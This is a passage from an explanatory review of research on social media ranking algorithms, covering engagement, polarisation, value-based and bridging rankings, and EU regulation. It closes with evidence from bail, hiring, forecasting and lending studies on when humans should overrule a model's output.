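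Across all tweets, users liked the ranked selection slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. So engagement carried some information about what people valued, but it was misleading for political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The two-selves model predicts this combination of more time spent and less wanted content when content becomes more moreish.

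The ranking didn't create a filter bubble. Tweets from the user's political opponents made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from the user's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. One would expect this if people often respond to opponents.

Comparing the two feeds only partly separates the ranking's effect from that of people's choice of whom to follow, because earlier recommendations had influenced that choice. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4, instead of readers, labeled the tweets' emotions and hostility.

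### Which kinds of engagement conflict with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values rather than their opinion of each post. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A browser extension collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

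The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. The ranking favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and disfavoured posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

A rank correlation compares these results with what each person valued. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relation. The table shows the average correlation between people's own values and the values in each group of posts.

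| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Favoured by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies did not follow this pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the study as finding that people engage more with posts they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table show the reverse.

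Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the sample, but the ranking may have given them much more influence. In the code X released in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. With that code's weights, replies would contribute between half and two-thirds of the three actions' combined score, depending on how the rest divide between likes and reposts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, the ranking learns to show them more such posts, and they argue again.

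The evidence for that loop is weak. The engagement data contain 961 actions by 149 people, and the figures for replies are based on about 65 of those actions. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

A general leaning towards conservative posts would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap between the parties. The researchers estimated the ranking's preferences from all users' posts together, so the figures seem to describe its general leaning rather than how well it fitted each person. If the ranking places conservative posts higher for any reason, it will match Democrats' values less well, whether or not they reply to anything. The posts with the most engagement across the platform also matched Republicans' values better, which could produce such a leaning.

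The parties differed again in a replication, where the correlation with the ranking was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. It is therefore safer to say that X's ranking conflicted with Democrats' values than to say it conflicted with everyone's.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Unlike these two studies, the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) changed what people saw over a longer period. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

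The table gives each effect in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on the same feed. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
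| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching to the algorithmic feed made people use X more without measurably increasing their satisfaction with life. That is weak evidence that the extra use was worthless, because seven weeks of a different feed would have to matter a great deal to change how satisfied someone is with life. The changes in opinion are harder to dismiss. For example, 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

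Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects, presumably because people who had used it for years had long since followed conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and that people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than among those who had never switched.

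People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to new content than the other group. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the results, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for revealed preference, because the ranking influenced which accounts people followed, even though those follows look like deliberate choices. A model trained on them would partly be learning from its own earlier recommendations, as in the football posts example.

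### The experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not change detectably. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes another experiment from the same election, with 23,377 Facebook users. It cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of the eight measures of attitudes changed, including hostility between parties, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

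The results from X partly explain these findings. The experiment with chronological feeds only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. But this doesn't support the claim that ranking makes people more polarised, because polarisation on X didn't change in either direction. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their political opponents, but they asked immediately after each tweet, and the feeling may have faded within the hour.

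Supporters of the claim reply that these experiments can't measure the effect of changing the incentives for everyone. Changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's as it was, so politicians and activists still have the same reasons to write angry posts. Supporters also argue that polarisation may be too stable to move much in a few weeks. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and another in which researchers changed hostility between parties by re-ranking posts on X. So polarisation can change during an experiment, but switching to a chronological feed doesn't seem to be enough to change it.

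None of this shows that engagement is a good proxy for what users value. The Meta experiments measured political attitudes, which can stay the same while someone spends an hour a day on posts they would rather not have seen.

### Whether to believe what users say

Most of the evidence against engagement as a measure of what users value comes from asking people what they want, and people may give answers that make them look good. Someone who says she wants in-depth reporting may skip it every time it appears. For this reason, economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their survey answers.

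The design of the Twitter study removes some of this bias. Each user rated tweets from both feeds, so a habit of saying yes too often would raise both averages equally. But a user who enjoys angry tweets and is embarrassed to admit it would still bias the comparison, because the ranked feed contained more of them.

But the answers weren't especially fair-minded. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The ten favourites were less hostile than the ranked feed, mainly because they included fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. People who only wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected both kinds of attack.

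This result also complicates the idea that people's considered preferences are better than their impulses. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, while favouring one's own race or religion is more automatic. If so, asking people what they want would reduce some biases and preserve others.

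Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they had not engaged with the reliable sources significantly more.

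The study can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers left out the four people who had none and analysed only 20 of the rest. They also defined a gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category at most one coin. If each type of post was its own category, one coin is close to an even share, which would be 1.25 coins (ten coins across eight posts).

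To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim and colleagues then asked participants to design a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The resulting feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed sorted by popularity, and a similar mix of political views. However, people may choose more worthwhile reading for a stranger than they want for themselves. The balance of political views may also be partly due to the 15 posts on offer, which the researchers had selected to include both sides.

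Stated and revealed preferences don't have to conflict. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. If that is right, survey answers contain information about later behaviour that clicks don't, and even a company that cares only about behaviour has a reason to survey its users.

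### Rankings that have since changed

All these results come from older ranking systems. The Meta experiments used the Facebook and Instagram feeds of 2020. Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking system as it was in February 2023, Gauthier and colleagues as it was in summer 2023, and Epstein and colleagues as it was in autumn 2024. X has since replaced the network that makes its predictions and reduced the weight it gives to replies.

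After the study of values appeared in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

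Suppose a user has a 10% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 1% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. Under the old rule, the provocation gained ten times as much as the photo from predicted replies. With the new multiplier, the photo gains one and a half times as much as the provocation. Using the author's identity as a clue to why the user would reply is sensible, because people probably argue with strangers more than with friends. But a furious reply to a friend still counts as much as a kind one, and Bier gave no data to support the multiplier. Researchers could check it by collecting For You feeds again and repeating the comparison with users' values.

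## Ranking systems that include other values

When X multiplied predicted replies to friends' posts, it reweighted something its formula already predicted. A platform can also add terms for things other than engagement. Researchers have tested several such terms on real feeds, and partisan hostility usually fell a little. The effects on platform use were mixed.

### New terms in the formula

Let E be a post's engagement score, the weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies and so on. An extended formula might be

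$$\text{score} = w_E E + w_S S + w_B B - w_H H$$

S is the predicted chance that the user would say the post was worth their time. A platform can survey a small sample of users and train a model on their answers to predict everyone else's. B is the post's approval across a political divide, for example the lower of its predicted approval rates among Democrats and Republicans. Researchers call ranking by such a measure bridging. H is the probability that the post is hostile, which a language model can estimate from the text.

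The table shows two rankings of three invented posts. In the last row, engagement keeps a weight of 1 and each other term has a weight of 0.5.

| | Insult aimed at Republicans | Guide to new flood defences | Celebrity gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, E | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Chance of "worth my time", S | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Approval, Democrats / Republicans | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
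| Lower approval rate, B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chance that it is hostile, H | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score from engagement only | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score from all four terms | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The new weights reverse the order. The insult and the gossip have the same average approval, 40%, but the insult's lower rate is much lower than the gossip's. The guide now ranks first, but cutting the survey weight from 0.5 to 0.4 would put the gossip ahead of it.

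### Letting users set the weights

A language model can also score posts for much broader values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had GPT-4o rate how strongly each post on X expressed each of the 19 basic values from Epstein and colleagues' study. Ratings run from 0 to 6. The user gives each value j a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

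$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j v_j$$

A post rated 6 for caring and 0 for everything else scores 6 for a user who weights caring at 1 and −6 for a user who weights it at −1.

GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a single human rater's ratings did (1.07). But a rating of 0 covers both posts that ignore a value and posts that contradict it. A post mocking kindness and a post about the weather could both get 0 for caring, so raising the weight on caring wouldn't push the first below the second.

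In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. In another, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted. They identified their feed in 72.6% of trials if they had changed one value, and in 61.5% if they had changed more than one. Guessing would give 50%, so if people either recognised the feed or guessed, a 61.5% success rate means they recognised it in 23% of trials.

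The sliders changed the feeds a great deal. Among people who could adjust all 19, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). But each experiment lasted a single session and tested whether people could recognise the feeds, not whether they would keep using them or be glad they had.

### Approval from both sides

X already uses bridging outside its main feed. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X originally displayed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. On 28 February 2022 it switched to a model that predicts the rating r that person u gives note n:

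$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater is. The model infers the rater's position f_u and the note's position f_n from past ratings, and their product is high when the rater and the note are on the same side. That term accounts for partisan approval, so i_n measures the remaining approval. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

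*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. A measure of how cleanly contributors divided into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The paper also suggests that notes became more helpful, although independent evaluators' scores for 160 notes did not differ significantly between the periods (p = 0.155).

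The cause is hard to establish because Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. The invasion probably changed what people wrote notes about, and the study didn't examine topics.

Requiring approval from both sides also leaves many notes undecided. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which only about 13% of posts with a note had one displayed, and notes took 26 hours on average to appear. Reposts on X have a half-life of about 6 hours. At that rate, about 95% of reposts happen before a typical note appears.

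### Moving hostile posts down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the hostility term alone. In summer 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

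For one group, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. For another, it added flagged posts, which raised the number by 23%. Each group had its own control group. After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result was barely statistically significant, but they are less likely to be due to chance because the two groups changed in opposite directions. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, though the survey afterwards found no lasting effect on emotions.

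*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported no significant effect on engagement. In the published version, however, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

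### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative rankings, run around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers tested five rankings, three chosen through a competition and two they chose themselves. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. A browser extension applied the alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit at once.

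The first two result columns are in standard deviations, and a negative number for experience means it got worse. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day, three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
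| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
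| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.19 |

Polarisation here means the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other. On the 100-degree scale, the gap averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier X experiment, but that figure counts only warmth towards the other party, so only the part of the 1.5 that came from warmer feelings towards the other party is comparable.

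Well-being, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence didn't change detectably. News knowledge didn't either, even with the ranking that added news. General trust in other people rose slightly.

The reported standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the fall in polarisation and 0.002 for the worse experience. The study had ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, which only the second result meets. On its own, the experiment gives weaker evidence that the rankings reduced polarisation than that they made people's experience slightly worse. The earlier X experiment makes the fall in polarisation more believable.

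The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the worse experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts and had almost no effect on experience.

### Whether engagement suffered

The paper's full title says that the rankings reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". The results for each platform support this only in part.

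| Change per person per day, all rankings together | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of active use | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |
| Likes, shares and other actions | −0.24* | +0.41* | −0.04 | +0.13 |

Use fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit but rose by about 11% on X. Total use fell by about 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 5%. The title is accurate for X and for the total number of actions, but not for time on Facebook or Reddit, and those two companies earn nothing from extra minutes on X. Stafford also points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms.

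Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had become so infuriating that people used X more when the researchers softened it. Some people may also have moved time from Facebook to X. In a check that left out everyone who had used X before the rankings began, Facebook use hardly fell (by 0.02 minutes a day). But when the researchers left out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, total time on the three platforms fell significantly, so the favourable total depends on the regular X users.

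The extension also worked only on computers. Anyone who disliked the new feed could open the unaltered one on a phone, and the study would have recorded only that they used the feed less on their computer.

Many people dropped out as well:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Completed the survey before the election | 5,700 |
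| Completed the survey in January 2025 | 3,739 |

The first of these losses can't have biased the comparison, because everyone kept the normal ranking for at least two weeks after signing up. The later losses could have, but the treatment and control groups completed surveys at nearly the same rate, and a check of recorded traits found no sign that different kinds of people had stayed in each group. Dropout mainly limits whom the results describe, because the 5,294 people who still had the extension by January may have been unusually tolerant of changes to their feeds. If some people removed the extension because they disliked the new ranking, the time figures also understate how much use a platform would lose.

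The study ran for six months, but people had the new rankings for only about three or four months before the last survey, because the two bridging rankings started in early September and the others in October. That is still much longer than the single week of altered feeds in the earlier X experiment.

Stray argues in a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would then cover phones, users who became less polarised would share less polarising posts, and the incentives for journalists and politicians would change. The experiment couldn't test this.

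### Feeds on Bluesky and in the laboratory

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can rank posts themselves instead of rearranging a company's ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post very often.

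The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The third feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This result is better for users than the Challenge's, but Bluesky's users lean left and had chosen a platform without a single dominant ranking.

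None of the feeds significantly changed how people posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that ranking affects what people see and believe about others than to the claim that it affects how they behave.

University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports a more controlled test by Jason Burton and colleagues. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after seeing a feed of three posts. Of the five rankings tested, the one that showed posts approved by the reader's own political side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated its posts as more insightful.

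Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A ranking that chose posts likely to improve the group's accuracy made the group more accurate than either random or engagement-based ranking did.

Burton and colleagues call the worst ranking "personalised engagement", but unlike X's system, it doesn't also promote posts that people argue with. Three posts are also far fewer than people see on a normal visit. The readers' ratings may be the most useful result, because they show a limit of the survey term S. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful people found them could have made its users' beliefs less accurate.

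### Who chooses the weights

Every ranking in these experiments depends on someone's judgments. In the Challenge, the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking gives compassion a weight of 1/6, and gives moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation −1/18 each. A post that mourns the victims of a massacre and condemns the killers might score 0.9 for compassion and 0.9 for each of the other three, and the four terms would then add up to zero. Some people would say that the outrage is justified and shouldn't count against the post.

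Researchers can limit their influence by reordering posts instead of deleting them. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. But few people scroll far enough to see a post that has dropped hundreds of places.

According to Northwestern's account, Brady's feed lowered the chance of toxic posts and raised the chance of constructive ones, which requires a decision about content. Brady, however, told Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the feed makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out how much influence each user has.

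Bridging gives part of the decision to the two sides of a divide, since neither can promote a post alone, but someone still has to choose which divide to bridge. If it is the one between Democrats and Republicans, a post that matters a great deal to a small religious minority may rank low because neither party cares about it. Diverse Approval used a language model to estimate what an average member of each party would think, instead of having members vote, and the researchers didn't systematically check the estimates.

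Sliders let users set the weights themselves, but some people in the 19-slider experiment found the number of choices overwhelming. Most users would probably keep the platform's default weights, so the company would still be choosing for them.

### Echo chambers and gaming

People who set their own weights mostly ask for more of what they already value. Among the 47 participants who could use all 19 sliders, 94% chose weights that correlated positively with their own values, and a weight of −1 lets a user push posts that express a value they dislike down the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the risk of one-sided feeds and suggest limiting how far a value's level in one user's feed can differ from its usual level in other people's, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Nobody has yet tested either remedy over weeks of use. A value is broader than an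 opinion, though, so a feed full of posts about caring could still include both sides of an argument about health insurance.

New signals can fail in the same way as engagement once people have a reason to inflate them. If a ranking rewards compassionate language, a company can add a sympathetic sentence to its advertisements. A signal can also fail before anyone tries to exploit it. In the Challenge, the researchers dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly measured comment length.

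Community Notes may be a real example. New contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues suggest that "not helpful" is the easier rating to give, because one obvious flaw justifies it, while "helpful" requires checking the sources. This could explain why negative ratings became more common.

Bridging is probably harder to exploit than a score based on wording, because it requires approval from people who usually disagree. A group could still build up accounts that pretend to belong to the other side. Almost everyone who wrote the posts in the feed experiments didn't know about the new rankings, so the experiments can't show how serious this problem would be or confirm Stray's hope that better rankings would lead to better posts.

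### Why platforms might adopt them

The Challenge results give X, but not Facebook or Reddit, a commercial reason to try such a ranking. The argument for the survey term is that a platform may accept less use today if it expects people to remain users for longer. However, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that companies often decide which changes to launch based on engagement.

Adoption is easiest where users can choose their own feed. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create such rankings. Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary for the large platforms to adopt them.

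### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders, though it doesn't specify which values they must include. Online platforms must explain in their terms of service the main factors that determine what they recommend. If they offer several rankings, they must make it easy for users to switch between them.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data to predict traits such as their interests. They must assess every year whether their systems, including recommenders, create risks to elections, public debate or mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The steps listed in the law include changing the ranking. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

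A chronological feed satisfies the rule on profiling, but so would a list of the country's most popular posts, which still ranks by engagement. Switching people to a chronological feed on Facebook, Instagram and X had no detectable effect on polarisation. The duty to reduce risks could affect the ranking formula more, but regulators first have to show that a particular ranking causes a particular harm.

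The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of the company's recommender, including its move to a system based on Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act, citing the app's endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations. By then the Commission had not fined any platform for how it ranks posts.

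## When to overrule or set aside the model's output

A model will still make mistakes after engineers improve its training and objective, so the people who act on its output need to know when not to follow it.

### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula may be right about nine in ten men who match those facts, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it, because none of its inputs records the injury.

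Most things an observer notices are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. A 90% chance that the man will go out means odds of nine to one. Staying at home becomes more likely only if the observation is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A newly broken leg easily meets this condition. If looking tired is twice as common among people who stay at home, it lowers the chance of his going out only to 82%. An observer who overrules the formula whenever the man looks tired will then be wrong about four times in five.

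Experts working without a formula have rarely predicted more accurately than one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later preface, which cites a review of 136 studies and reports that informal judgment was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. More recent studies have examined what happens when people see a model's output and can overrule it.

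### Overrides by judges and hiring managers

In one large American city, judges deciding on bail receive an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). As in the New York bail study, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

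On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

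In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*) showed a judge a risk score and recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25% of the hearings where the judge saw it and 30% of those where the judge didn't. The rate of mistaken decisions didn't change. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, at least in predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

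The two results can both be right. In the hearings without the score, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Many of the algorithm's extra mistakes were recommendations of bail for people who would have behaved well without it, and a more lenient cut-off might have avoided some of them. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

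*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that gave job applicants a test with a green, yellow or red result. Managers could make exceptions by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, and they made about 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time.

Managers who make many exceptions may differ from the rest in other ways, and the data don't show which applicants had turned down an offer. But some applicants whom managers passed over in favour of one rated red were later hired by the same firm. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and the yellows about 12% longer. Records of hourly output from six of the firms gave no sign that managers were choosing faster workers over ones who would stay longer.

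### Conditions under which overrides help

Companies that forecast demand for thousands of products often let planners adjust the model's forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined six studies covering about 147,000 forecasts. Adjustments improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the change was large. *Judgmental adjustments*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, advises planners to adjust only when they have important information that the model lacks, and notes that large adjustments tend to be the most accurate. This is probably because planners need a definite reason to make a large change, whereas a small one may be only a hunch.

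Limiting how many times people can override an algorithm can make them save overrides for the strongest cases. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers who restock vending machines in China. Workers who could freely reduce the algorithm's orders cut stock by 1.95%, but sales fell by 1.19%. Workers who could reduce the orders for only two products per machine cut stock by 1.28% without losing sales.

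People also tend to give their own opinion the same weight in every case. Suppose the food shop's model forecasts sales of 100 sandwiches. If the manager knows the office is closed that day, she should replace this with her own forecast of 60. On days when she has no such information, she should leave the model's forecast alone. If she always averages the two, she makes 80 sandwiches when the office is closed and makes good forecasts worse on the other days.

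People tend to average their own forecast with an algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information it lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports that this habit increased prediction error by 20–61% in an online experiment. Showing people which variables the algorithm used cut their error by 25%. Encouraging them to depart from its forecast only because of information it didn't have cut the error by 34%.

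Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers improved on an accurate algorithm by correcting a few of its mistakes, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Officers who could see the main reasons for the algorithm's output didn't overrule it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers added more profit when they gathered information missing from the formal records, and less when their own interests differed from the lender's.

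Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, looked at calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others.

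The staff may not have realised that any score was wrong, but they didn't need to, because they kept using what they had heard on the call and what they could look up in the family's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well.

In medicine, too, extra information seems to matter more than a second opinion on the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. People and models can also work separately and pool their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which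 groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate.

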